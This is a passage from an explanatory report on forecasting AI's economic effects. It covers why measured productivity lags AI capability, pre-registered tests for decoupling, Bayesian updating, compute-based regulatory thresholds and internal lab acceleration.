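| Young workers' employment gap, all adjustments | 5.7 points | 16 points |
| Earnings of Danish workers | about 0.5 percent | about 1.4 percent |
| Test scores of 1,000 pupils randomised individually | 0.06 standard deviations | 0.18 standard deviations |
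| Difference in the share who are lonely | 0.8 points | 2.4 points |

The loneliness survey is precise enough to detect a small difference but can't identify its cause. In the US employment data, adjusting for education and other factors makes a causal interpretation more plausible but raises the smallest detectable gap to 16 points. The adjusted estimate of 8 points is therefore compatible with both no effect and an effect as large as the original estimate. Trials that assign AI to whole schools or classes need more pupils than the table implies, because pupils in the same class share a teacher.

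National productivity is the least sensitive indicator relative to the effects forecasters expect. The calculation from hours of use gave a gain of about 0.25 points a year, less than a tenth of what the test would reliably detect. Furman's preferred forecast, according to 冯, is that productivity growth could rise from 1.5 to about 2.5 percent a year. Three years of data would reveal such a rise less than one time in five. More years of data would lower the detection threshold, but never below about 1.2 points, because 12 years is too short to establish the old average precisely.

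## Telling a delay from a lasting gap

AI capability has risen much faster than its measured effects on output and jobs, and the possible explanations for this gap lead to different predictions. If firms are still learning to use AI, productivity will catch up. If AI can't yet do some essential tasks, productivity will lag until it can. If institutions are slow to change, better models alone won't help much. The gap may also be smaller than it looks, because benchmarks exaggerate how useful models are or official statistics miss part of what AI produces.

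Several of these explanations can be true at once. The economic historian Paul David argued that economists should expect this whenever a major new technology spreads. A forecaster therefore has to estimate how much of the gap each explanation accounts for.

### Delay

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that one could see the computer age "everywhere but in the productivity statistics" (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018, *The Productivity J-Curve*). Computers had by then been spreading for roughly two decades. US productivity growth about doubled between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, so at least some of the missing effect was only delayed.

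David offered a historical parallel in a 1990 paper on electric motors. Electric light bulbs were available by 1879, but in 1900 only 3 percent of US homes had electric lighting and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in factories, according to Faster, Please!, a newsletter on economics and technology. A steam-powered factory ran on one huge engine, with several floors stacked around it and drive belts all turning at the same speed, according to History News Network. Replacing the engine with a large electric motor left this layout unchanged and saved little, so factory owners had little reason to hurry. The big savings came later, when owners gave machines their own motors and arranged them in the order of the work.

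David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute a marked acceleration in US manufacturing productivity after the First World War to this new kind of factory, which saved both capital and labour in many industries. That breadth makes electrification a more convincing cause than a lucky invention in one industry.

Historians chose electricity and computers because they eventually had large effects, which weakens the parallel with AI. Plenty of promising inventions had little effect in their first 20 years or afterwards. If an explanation allows 40 years for results, almost any disappointing decade is consistent with it. AI also runs on computers that firms already own, so the part of the delay that came from replacing equipment should be much shorter, though firms still have to reorganise their work.

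#### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation can even lower measured productivity before raising it. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson consider general-purpose technologies, which spread widely, keep improving and lead to further inventions. To benefit from one, a firm has to train staff and design new processes. These are investments, like buying a machine, but national accounts mostly don't record them as output.

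A hypothetical firm has 100 workers who each produce one unit a year. For two years, ten of them stop producing and redesign the firm's work around AI. In the third year everyone returns to production, and the new process raises output by 12 percent.

| Year | Workers producing | Workers redesigning | Measured output | Output including the redesign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
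| 1 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 112 | 112 |

Measured productivity falls 10 percent in the first year and jumps 24 percent in the third. If statisticians counted the redesign as output, productivity would hold steady and then rise 12 percent. So measured growth is too low at first and too high later, and a graph of the error looks like a J. Even the 12 percent overstates the gain in efficiency, because part of it is the return on two years of hidden investment.

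Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimate this investment from share prices. If a firm buys $1 million of computers and its market value rises by $3 million, they attribute the other $2 million mainly to training, new processes and similar assets. By this method, they find that US total factor productivity was 11.3 percent above the official measure at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent above at the end of 2017. This implies that productivity grew about 0.3 percentage points a year faster than the official figure over those 13 years. They found that AI's effects were still small at the time, but growing.

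Using share prices to estimate companies' hidden assets, such as training and know-how, would be risky for AI in 2026. Share prices also reflect hopes about future profits, so an analyst could mistake a bubble for a large stock of these assets. When chip shares lost a quarter of their value in two months, hardly any training or know-how disappeared.

Staff do spend time learning to use AI, so the J-curve could plausibly hide a few tenths of a percentage point of annual growth, but a full point is much harder to believe. Unmeasured investment lowers measured growth only while it is rising. To hide a gain of 1 percentage point a year for three years, it would have to rise by 1 percent of output each year, until it reached 3 percent of output, which is more than twice Furman's estimate of above-trend spending on data centres.

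Evidence from individual firms supports the basic pattern. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites Census Bureau data showing that industrial AI disrupted production at early adopters in the short run, but that most of these firms improved in the medium term. If the same happens with generative AI, firms that adopted it in 2024 should be ahead of similar firms that adopted it in 2026, and the later group should catch up after about the same number of years.

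### Bottlenecks

Waiting doesn't help if the remaining work is something AI can't do. Suppose AI makes a share s of a job k times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. If the worker still does the same mix of tasks, total output rises by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − s + s ÷ k).

| Share of working time AI speeds up | Twice as fast | 10 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
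| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 20 |

If AI helps with half of the job, going from a tenfold speed-up to an instant result raises output by only 10 percent. Capability on those tasks could therefore improve greatly with almost no effect on total output. But the table also supports forecasts of a sudden acceleration. Once AI does its tasks instantly, extending it from 80 to 95 percent of the job quadruples output, so a long period of modest gains could end quickly when AI takes over the last few tasks.

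Workers can also change their mix of tasks. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) considers an engineer who spends four hours a day writing four documents and four hours writing four code changes. AI then halves the time per code change. The old day's work now takes six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33 percent. If the engineer still splits the day equally between the two tasks, they produce four documents and eight code changes, which would have taken 12 hours without AI, a gain of 50 percent. The gain in value lies between these two figures, and is 41 percent in METR's example, where documents and code are partial substitutes.

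The range widens as AI improves. In a similar example where AI makes code changes five times as fast, the three figures are 67, 124 and 200 percent. Estimates based on how long people's current work would have taken without AI therefore tend to exaggerate AI's value. Some of that work is what METR calls "Cadillac tasks", which people do only because AI has made them quick.

#### From tasks to the whole economy

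In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu used task-based arithmetic to estimate AI's effect on the US economy over ten years. About 20 percent of tasks were exposed to AI, and firms would find it profitable to automate 23 percent of those, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. With average cost savings of 14.4 percent on those tasks, total factor productivity would rise by a total of 0.046 × 0.144, or 0.66 percent, over the decade.

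The method is sound for small changes, but the inputs are now old. The savings came from experiments with early chatbots, and the 23 percent came from a study of computer vision. Later in 2024, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put other published estimates into the same framework and got a median gain of 0.68 percentage points a year, about ten times as much.

Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory of Anthropic reached a still higher figure in 2025. According to METR, they found that people regularly used Claude for about 11 percent of tasks, weighted by wages, and that it cut the time per task by 80 percent, a fivefold speedup. The standard formula then gives a gain of 0.11 × ln 5, or roughly 17 percent. Most of the difference from Acemoglu's result comes from the savings per task, which are about 11 times as large.

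That formula assumes that people can partly substitute one task for another. If they had to keep the old mix of tasks, the same inputs would give a gain of only about 10 percent. METR also thinks the 17 percent is probably too high, because the 80 percent saving applies to particular requests to Claude, while the 11 percent refers to broad groups of tasks. For example, a translator might spend ten hours a week on "translating documents" but use Claude only for passages that used to take two of those hours. Working five times as fast on those passages saves 1.6 hours, which is 16 percent of the ten hours, not 80 percent.

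AI laboratories have the same bottlenecks. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that coding agents have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, though others at METR disagree. The gain is far below eightfold because research output grows more slowly than the amount of code. For example, if a 1 percent increase in code raises research output by a third of a percent, eight times as much code doubles research output.

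If bottlenecks are the main cause of the gap, work should pile up at the steps that still need people, such as code review or clinical trials. Wages and prices for those steps should rise relative to those for other steps. A backlog that remains after a firm has used AI for several years would be better evidence of a bottleneck than one at a firm that has just started using it.

### Slow institutions

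Some bottlenecks come from rules and habits instead of the limits of AI, a point on which Narayanan and Kapoor build their argument in *AI as Normal Technology*. They separate inventing AI methods from developing products, deciding to use them, and diffusion, which can require changes to firms, laws and social norms. Narayanan's slides illustrate these stages with language models, an AI code editor and people who use it to make simple apps. Each stage has its own speed limit, so the final effects could take decades even if methods improve very quickly.

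The essay's best evidence comes from decisions where mistakes can have serious consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of machine learning to predict people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most used statistical techniques that were decades old. Caution was often justified. For example, a sepsis prediction tool from the medical software company Epic looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it partly relied on doctors having noticed the problem.

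Other limits apply even where safety isn't the issue. Much of what an organisation knows isn't written down, so each one has to learn for itself how to fit AI into its work.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster change, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It argues that the most aggressive users, rather than the most cautious institutions, set the pace. It cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to buy anything. Hours of use may also be a poor measure of importance, since people spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon. Most importantly, AI laboratories face few regulations and use their own newest models immediately.

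The doctors' example shows that individuals can get around a slow institution, but not that hospitals treat more patients or get better results, which also depend on staffing, beds and insurance rules. The argument about laboratories is stronger, but it implies a wider gap for a while. If laboratories adopt AI immediately and hospitals don't, capability will speed up before health care does. That pattern fits METR's November 2026 estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and the small productivity effects that Furman describes.

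Later exchanges have narrowed the disagreement. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor warned readers not to treat disappointment with GPT-5 as support for their thesis, because the thesis is that strong models spread slowly, and a weak model is no evidence for that. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan said the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan wrote that they take AI's potential to transform society seriously but expect human and organisational change to set the pace.

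theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, argues that the whole dispute over whether AI is a normal technology depends on whether it will eventually do everything people can do, including managing other AI systems. Such AI would remove many bottlenecks inside firms, but a law that requires a doctor's signature would still apply. *AI is Not Normal Technology* disputes the comparisons with how fast earlier technologies spread, and adds that even a slow change can be unlike anything before it. The historian of technology Lee Vinsel disagrees. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), he calls the adoption of generative AI so ordinary that it is boring.

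Comparing states with different rules can test the institutional explanation. Utah, for example, now allows an AI system to issue some prescriptions without a doctor's visit. If institutions are the main limit, costs and waiting times should fall there before they fall in otherwise similar states with access to the same models. A better model should make little difference where the rules stay the same.

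### Benchmark scores and real work

Narayanan and Kapoor also question an assumption behind all the explanations so far, that models are as capable as their scores suggest. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 percent on the US bar exam, but the exam tests recall of legal knowledge, which language models are good at, more than the skills lawyers need with clients. Tasks that are easy to score are often the least typical of professional work.

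In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers a set task and found that AI made them about 21 percent faster, though with a wide margin of error. In an earlier trial, programmers using AI wrote a simple web server in 56 percent less time. Both tasks resembled benchmark questions, because the researchers defined them in advance and a newcomer could complete them.

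In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested AI on people's actual work. They recruited 16 developers who had contributed to large, mature software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do anyway, which took about two hours each. The researchers randomly chose whether to allow AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

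Tasks took 19 percent longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. The developers had expected AI to save 24 percent of their time, and after finishing they still believed it had saved 20 percent. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of nearly 40 percent.

Screen recordings and interviews suggest some reasons. The developers knew their code very well, and the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of its suggestions and spent 9 percent of their time checking and correcting its output. Becker and colleagues say AI could still greatly speed up work on new projects or unfamiliar code.

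A model that sometimes succeeds can still slow people down, so AI capability can improve for years before it saves any time. Further improvement can then save a lot. Suppose a developer needs two hours to make a change by hand, and 20 minutes to ask an AI for it and check the answer. If the answer is no good, the developer makes the change by hand. With a 10 percent success rate, the average time is 128 minutes, or 7 percent longer than without AI. A 25 percent success rate saves 8 percent of the time, a 50 percent rate saves a third and a 90 percent rate saves almost three-quarters.

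#### The 2026 follow-up

The trial tested models from early 2025, so it can't show how AI affects developers now. METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18 percent less time for the ten developers who returned from the first trial (interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more) and 4 percent less time for the new recruits (interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more).

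METR considers these results unreliable because so many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, particularly after METR cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Others ran several AI agents at once and couldn't say how long each task had taken.

A trial can miss much of AI's benefit if developers leave out the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves 5 percent of the time on six of them and 60 percent on the other four, so it saves 27 percent in total. If the developer leaves three of those four out of the trial, the measured saving falls to 13 percent.

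*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalyses the data and finds a 6 percent speed-up overall, or 12 percent on the tasks where developers expected the most help. Adjusting for missing tasks and developers, with assumptions that deliberately favour AI, raises the overall figure to 20 percent. That is still far below the gains reported by the 349 technical workers METR (2026) surveyed, who thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Such self-reports are weak evidence, because developers in the first trial misjudged AI's effect by about 40 percentage points.

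Estimates based on finished code have a similar upward bias. Epoch AI calls its estimates of the effort AI saved on software an upper bound, because without AI the engineers would have built less or something different.

#### Tests based on real work

Tests can come closer to real work by changing who judges the result. The coding company Cognition launched *FrontierCode 2.0* in October 2026 to grade code changes on whether a project's maintainer would accept them. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 percent, the highest in its comparison. Models score close to the maximum on older programming tests that check only whether code runs correctly. In the simple example above, a success rate of 49 percent would already save about a third of a developer's time.

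The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture and video. People judge whether a client would accept the work. At the index's launch in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. That score is too old to describe the agents of December 2026, but it shows how large the gap was at the time between agents' exam results and their ability to produce saleable work.

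Large demonstrations can also be useful if outsiders can check them. In May 2026 Google announced that AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, point out that the prompt was many thousands of lines long and that Google released neither the code nor the logs, so nobody outside the company could tell how much the agents had copied from existing systems. The researchers still count the demonstration as further evidence that agents can work for very long periods without getting stuck.

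Overstated benchmark scores explain a gap in levels better than a gap in growth. If real-world usefulness were always half of what benchmarks suggest, usefulness and scores would grow at the same rate. Overstatement would explain a widening gap only if benchmarks became less representative over time, for instance because developers trained models more heavily on the kinds of task that tests contain. An analyst could check for this by comparing progress on FrontierCode with progress on older tests over the same months.

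### Output missing from the statistics

The remaining explanation is that AI's benefits have arrived but GDP doesn't include them. Economists value free services such as chatbots by asking how much money people would want in return for giving them up. In 2025 Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson used this method to estimate that generative AI was worth $97 billion a year to Americans beyond what they paid for it.

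That is about 0.3 percent of US GDP. Even if the whole benefit had appeared within two years, counting it would have added less than 0.2 percentage points to annual growth. The value has probably risen since, because more people use AI and the models are better. But GDP has always left out benefits of this kind, such as those from clean water and free television, so a fair comparison with earlier decades would have to count those too.

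Statisticians may also miss improvements in quality. If a chatbot subscription still costs $20 a month but the model is twice as useful, they should record a fall in price and a rise in real output. If households spend 0.1 percent of GDP on AI and its quality doubles in a year, missing the improvement would lower measured growth that year by about 0.1 percentage points.

Most business use of AI doesn't have this effect on the national total. When a law firm buys an AI service that has improved without a price change, statisticians may record too little output at the AI company. The law firm then seems to produce more from the same inputs, so its productivity looks too high by a matching amount. The errors cancel in GDP but distort comparisons between industries.

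Economists had a similar debate about free internet services when productivity growth slowed in the mid-2000s. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, Chad Syverson concluded in 2017 that mismeasured quality and free services were probably too small to explain the slowdown. They are likely to be a modest part of the explanation for AI too. If they were the main part, surveys should show the value users get from AI rising by hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

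### What each explanation predicts

Researchers can tell these explanations apart by comparing industries, firms that adopted AI at different times, and the prices of automated and unautomated work. National productivity figures can't separate them, because all of the explanations predict weak measured growth at first.

| Explanation | Timing | Industries | Firms | Prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Productivity dips or stays flat after adoption, then rises | Gains are largest where firms reorganise most | Later adopters follow the same path as early ones | Costs fall after reorganisation, not when the tools arrive |
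| Bottlenecks | Gains stay small until AI can do the remaining tasks, then come quickly | Gains come first where few steps need people | Backlogs persist even at experienced users | Wages and prices rise for the tasks AI can't do |
| Slow institutions | Gains follow changes in rules and practices, not model releases | Lightly regulated industries move first | New firms and individuals move before large organisations | Prices stay high where rules keep out new suppliers |
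| Benchmarks that overstate usefulness | Gains follow scores on real work with little delay | Gains are largest where answers are easy to check | Even experienced, reorganised firms gain little | Customers won't pay much more for higher benchmark scores |
| Mismeasured output | Benefits arrive with use, while official productivity stays flat | The missing gains are mostly in consumer services | Users benefit more than company sales suggest | Official prices fall more slowly than quality-adjusted ones |

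## Setting tests for decoupling and revising forecasts

A forecaster who looks for decoupling only after seeing the figures will usually find it. Every link has several possible series and many possible start dates, so some pair will seem to have come apart by chance. It is safer to write the test down before the data arrive. The written test should state:

1. the link and the two series that represent it, with their publishers, versions and units;
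2. the expected elasticity and the period used to estimate it;
3. the expected delay between a change in one series and the response in the other;
4. the threshold, meaning how far the relation has to move;
5. how long it has to stay there;
6. the rival explanations and the data that would exclude each one;
7. the results that would count against decoupling.

The length of time a relation must stay past its threshold matters as much as the threshold itself. Suppose noise alone pushes a relation past its threshold in one half-year out of ten. Over five years, the chance of at least one false alarm is 65 percent. If the relation has to stay past the threshold for two half-years in a row, the chance falls to about 8 percent. This holding time should also be at least as long as the expected delay, because a response expected to take two years can't be counted as missing after one.

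### Tests for four links

The table applies this procedure to four links. The thresholds are illustrative, and a forecaster with better data should change them before the test begins.

| Link | Series | Expected relation | Expected delay | Threshold | Holding time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending to compute | Capex of five large cloud companies; computing power of AI chips sold | Chip growth = capex growth × 1.49 | Up to 6 months | Chip growth below three-quarters of the expected factor | 2 years |
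| Compute to capability | R&D compute; ECI of the best models | About 20 points for each tenfold increase | 6 to 12 months | Below 10 or above 30 points | 18 months |
| Capability to adoption | ECI; log-odds of AI use by US firms | Log-odds rise 0.034 per ECI point | 1 to 2 years | Less than half the expected rise | 2 years |
| Adoption to outcomes | Share of work hours assisted by AI; output per hour in the same firms | Output rises 0.2 percent per percentage point of hours | 2 to 3 years | Less than a quarter of the expected rise | 3 years |

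**Spending to compute.** If capex grows by a factor of 1.7 in a year, chip sales should grow by a factor of about 2.5, and the threshold for decoupling is 1.9. Growth must stay below the threshold for two years, because a lull between chip generations could keep it there for more than one. The forecaster should also check whether companies have moved money from chips to buildings, and whether new chips do more useful work than their peak speed implies. Slower chip sales would count against decoupling if spending had slowed to match. If capex grew by a factor of only 1.3, for example, chip sales should grow by about 1.9, so growth near the threshold would be normal.

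**Compute to capability.** The figure of 20 points per order of magnitude is the ECI's rise of 14 points a year divided by the growth in frontier training compute, 0.70 orders of magnitude a year. R&D compute would be a better series, and a laboratory that has the data should recalculate the baseline from it. At the current pace of compute growth, reaching the lower threshold would mean that the ECI's rise slows from 14 to 7 points a year. The test could detect this slowdown, because comparing two models released 18 months apart can reliably reveal a change of about 5 points a year, given the usual uncertainty in ECI scores. Other possible explanations for a change include a refit of the index, new benchmarks that favour recent models, and developers moving compute from one stage of training to another.

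This test works only while compute keeps growing at roughly its old rate. If compute growth halved but algorithms kept improving as before, the gain per tenfold increase in compute would rise from 20 to 30 points, even though the underlying relation hadn't changed. After such a slowdown, the forecaster should instead check whether capability growth has fallen by 20 to 50 percent, the range that different accounts of algorithmic progress imply.

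**Capability to adoption.** About 25 percent of US firms used AI in late 2026. If the ECI keeps rising 14 points a year and its relation to adoption holds, 47 percent will use it two years later. A figure below 35 percent would cross the threshold. But firms that already use AI might be using it much more, so the forecaster should also look at the share of US work hours assisted by AI. That share was 6.3 percent in mid-2026 and would reach about 10 percent two years later at its recent pace. If adoption stalled while the share of hours kept growing at that pace, the slowdown would be in the number of new users, not in total use.

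Other rival explanations are a new survey question, a shortage of computing power and a natural ceiling on adoption. Benchmarks may also overstate what customers would gain from a better model. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 trial of six models on tasks from the organization's own work. None of the models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

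**Adoption to outcomes.** The expected relation assumes that AI makes each assisted hour 20 percent more productive. If the share of hours assisted by AI rises by 10 percentage points more in one group of firms than in another, output per hour should rise about 2 percent more in the first group. A difference below 0.5 percent would cross the threshold. To distinguish 2 percent from 0.5 percent reliably, researchers would need a standard error of about half a percentage point. They should also compare firms that adopted AI in different years to check whether productivity gains are delayed.

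A failure here would be better described as a lasting gap between AI's capabilities and its effects than as decoupling, because researchers have not yet established a stable relation between AI use and national output.

### Updating after two more years of small effects

Suppose researchers again find only small effects on productivity in 2027 and 2028. A forecaster wants to know how much these results favour a lasting gap over a delay. The delay hypothesis is that AI will eventually add 1 percentage point a year to productivity growth, while the lasting-gap hypothesis is that it will add only about 0.2 points. The forecaster starts by giving each hypothesis a probability of 50 percent.

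The evidence is a comparison of firms that estimates the effect at less than 0.5 points a year. Assume that such a study gives this result 80 percent of the time if the true effect is small, and 10 percent of the time if the full effect has arrived. Bayes' rule says how to revise the odds:

new odds of a lasting gap = old odds × P(evidence if lasting gap) ÷ P(evidence if delay).

The last term depends on the expected length of the delay. A forecaster who expects a delay of about a year after 2025 might give a 90 percent chance that the effect arrives by early 2027. The probability of a small measured effect is then 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.17. The odds of a lasting gap rise from 1 to 4.7 (0.8 ÷ 0.17), a probability of 82 percent. The table repeats the calculation for longer delays.

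| Expected delay after 2025 | Chance that the effect arrives by early 2027 | P(small measured effect if delay) | New probability of a lasting gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 year | 90% | 0.17 | 82% |
| About 2 years | 50% | 0.45 | 64% |
| About 10 years | 10% | 0.73 | 52% |

The same two years of data are strong evidence against a short delay but almost no evidence against a long one. A forecaster who expects a long delay would also have learned less if the study had found a large effect. The probability of a lasting gap would then have fallen to 19 percent for someone who expected a one-year delay, but only to 43 percent for someone who expected ten years.

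Most forecasters aren't sure how long the delay should be. Suppose one gives equal weight to the three delays in the table. After the small result, the probability of a lasting gap is 64 percent. Within the remaining 36 percent, the ten-year delay has more than half the weight, up from a third. So this forecaster should lower the probability that large economic effects come at all, and expect them years later if they do.

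Using national productivity figures instead of a comparison of firms would weaken the test, because ordinary variation would hide much of the effect. Over two years, the measured effect would fall below 0.5 points about 60 percent of the time if the true effect were small, and 33 percent of the time even if the full effect had arrived. After seeing a result below 0.5 points, the forecaster who expects a one-year delay would move only from 50 to 63 percent.

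### If capability outruns compute

Forecasts based on compute put milestones too late if algorithms improve faster than the forecaster assumed. For example, a milestone might need 1,000 times today's effective compute while training compute grows fivefold a year. It would be 2.6 years away if algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but 2.0 years away if efficiency grows sixfold a year.

Laws that rely on compute have a similar problem. The EU AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 training operations to identify models that pose "systemic risks". Epoch AI, in an essay written with contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, explains that this was a reasonable guide when the Act was drafted because pretraining then made up 90 to 99 percent of training compute. Reasoning training has since weakened the link between training compute and capability. OpenAI's o1-high probably needed less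 than 10 percent more training compute than GPT-4o, yet it scored 77 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, compared with GPT-4o's 48 percent. Some of that gain came from letting the model think for longer, which uses compute after training that doesn't count towards the threshold.

The official count can also leave out compute that affected the model. In distillation, a small model learns to imitate a larger one, and regulators typically count only the small model's training. The EU Act counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, which is model output used to train other models, but the former US executive order on AI did not.

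A fixed threshold can therefore miss capable models even as it covers more models overall. If efficiency triples each year, a capability that took 10^25 operations in 2024 takes about 10^24 in 2026, so developers can build models below the threshold that match those it was meant to cover. The number of models above any given threshold also grows as companies buy more chips. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 operations, so a regulator could review every model above that threshold and still miss frontier models. The EU's lower threshold is less likely to miss them, since a model at 7 × 10^25 is well above it.

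Epoch AI still sees a use for compute thresholds. Developers decide roughly how much compute to use before training starts, auditors can check the amount afterwards, and every company's compute can be measured in the same unit. That makes compute a reasonable first filter for choosing which models to examine, as long as evaluators then test what those models can do.

Other proposals use different triggers. Pachocki suggested that laboratories adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and cross each one only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough. But a limit based on loss alone would miss the gains from reinforcement learning, as Kaplan points out. IFP, a US think tank, would set thresholds on automated AI research. A company that exceeded one would have an incentive to move resources into spreading existing AI or making automated research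 safer.

### If investment falls or economic effects stay small

A fall in investment should change long-range capability forecasts more than short-range ones, because companies usually finish data centres that are already under construction. In Epoch AI's conservative scenario from 2025, developers use the clusters already under construction, then spending levels off, and the largest cluster in 2030 costs $30 billion instead of $200 billion. By 2030, 61 notable models still exceed 10^26 operations, compared with 235 in the median scenario.

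The direct loss of capability from a fall in investment might be modest. Based on the estimate from Meta's Llama models, a cluster with 6.7 times less computing power would lower a model's score by about 8 ECI points if the algorithms stayed the same. That is around half a year of progress at the recent rate. The larger risk is that laboratories would also have less compute for experiments, which could slow every later improvement. Forecasters should therefore watch R&D compute as well as the size of the largest training run.

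Small economic effects are a reason to lower forecasts of productivity or job losses, but they are weak direct evidence about the next model's abilities. They matter for capability forecasts mainly because they can reduce funding. If customers gain too little to renew their contracts, developers' revenue will fall short, investors may withdraw and compute growth will slow. Until that happens, a forecaster can expect both fast progress on difficult tasks and slow GDP growth without contradiction.

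### If AI speeds up research inside laboratories

An acceleration may not show in public indicators at first, because laboratories use models before they release them. Suppose a laboratory keeps its best model for four months before release. At 14 ECI points a year, its internal model is about 5 points ahead of its public one. If the pace doubles, the lead grows to about 9 points, and outsiders see no sign of the change for four months. Any danger from the internal model, such as its theft or its use in poorly supervised research, arises before then.

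Policy could widen this gap. Lifland (2026) warns in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that delaying only large training runs would create a "software overhang", in which researchers keep finding better algorithms but don't yet use them. Capability would seem to slow down, then jump when the next run went ahead.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that tests of released models can't show how much AI speeds up its own development, so outsiders need evidence from inside the laboratories. Staff surveys are weak evidence. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that a survey of how staff used models provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how Anthropic framed the questions. METR also criticised the report for overlooking that AI could greatly accelerate research before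 fully automating it.

Even an accurate survey would leave large uncertainty about how much AI speeds up overall progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that overall progress would double if AI made researchers work about five times as fast. Anthropic estimated that doubling would take roughly ten times the fourfold gain it had observed, or about 40-fold. A fourfold gain is therefore almost enough to double progress by the first estimate but far too small by the second.

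### Why forecasters disagree

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his forecast in 2026 mainly because of evidence about capability and research. Earlier that year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. His two main reasons are METR's findings at Anthropic and the speed of progress in fields where a computer can check the answer.

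In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) gives little weight to the lack of large effects in ordinary jobs. Replying to a reader who objected that AI was not transforming their workplace, he agrees that models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their productivity. He also rejects the idea that a system like GPT-6 can already automate all white-collar work. His forecast depends on AI research being easier to automate than most jobs, so slow adoption elsewhere is only weak evidence against it. Stronger evidence would be AI-led research failing to speed up progress.

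Patel reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) that the researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, puts the chance of such an explosion above 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. In 2025, Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued that most of AI's economic value would come from automating work across the economy, not from research and development. If they are right, slow progress in ordinary jobs is more informative than Patel's argument implies.

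Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that their probabilities are not hugely different. Erdil's 20 percent is odds of 1 to 4, so evidence four times as likely before an explosion as without one would bring him to 1 to 1, or 50 percent. Their predictions for 2027 offer an early check. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. If Erdil's predictions came true and superintelligence did not arrive, both should take that as support for the slower view.

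Individual forecasters often combine their views on capability and adoption into a single date. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in 2025, asks experts about the two separately. Conditional questions would make such a panel more useful. Experts could forecast the share of work hours that AI will assist in 2030, first if the ECI keeps rising at its present rate and then if it rises twice as fast. If the two forecasts were nearly the same, it would mean the experts expect something other than capability to limit adoption.

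### The data that would help most

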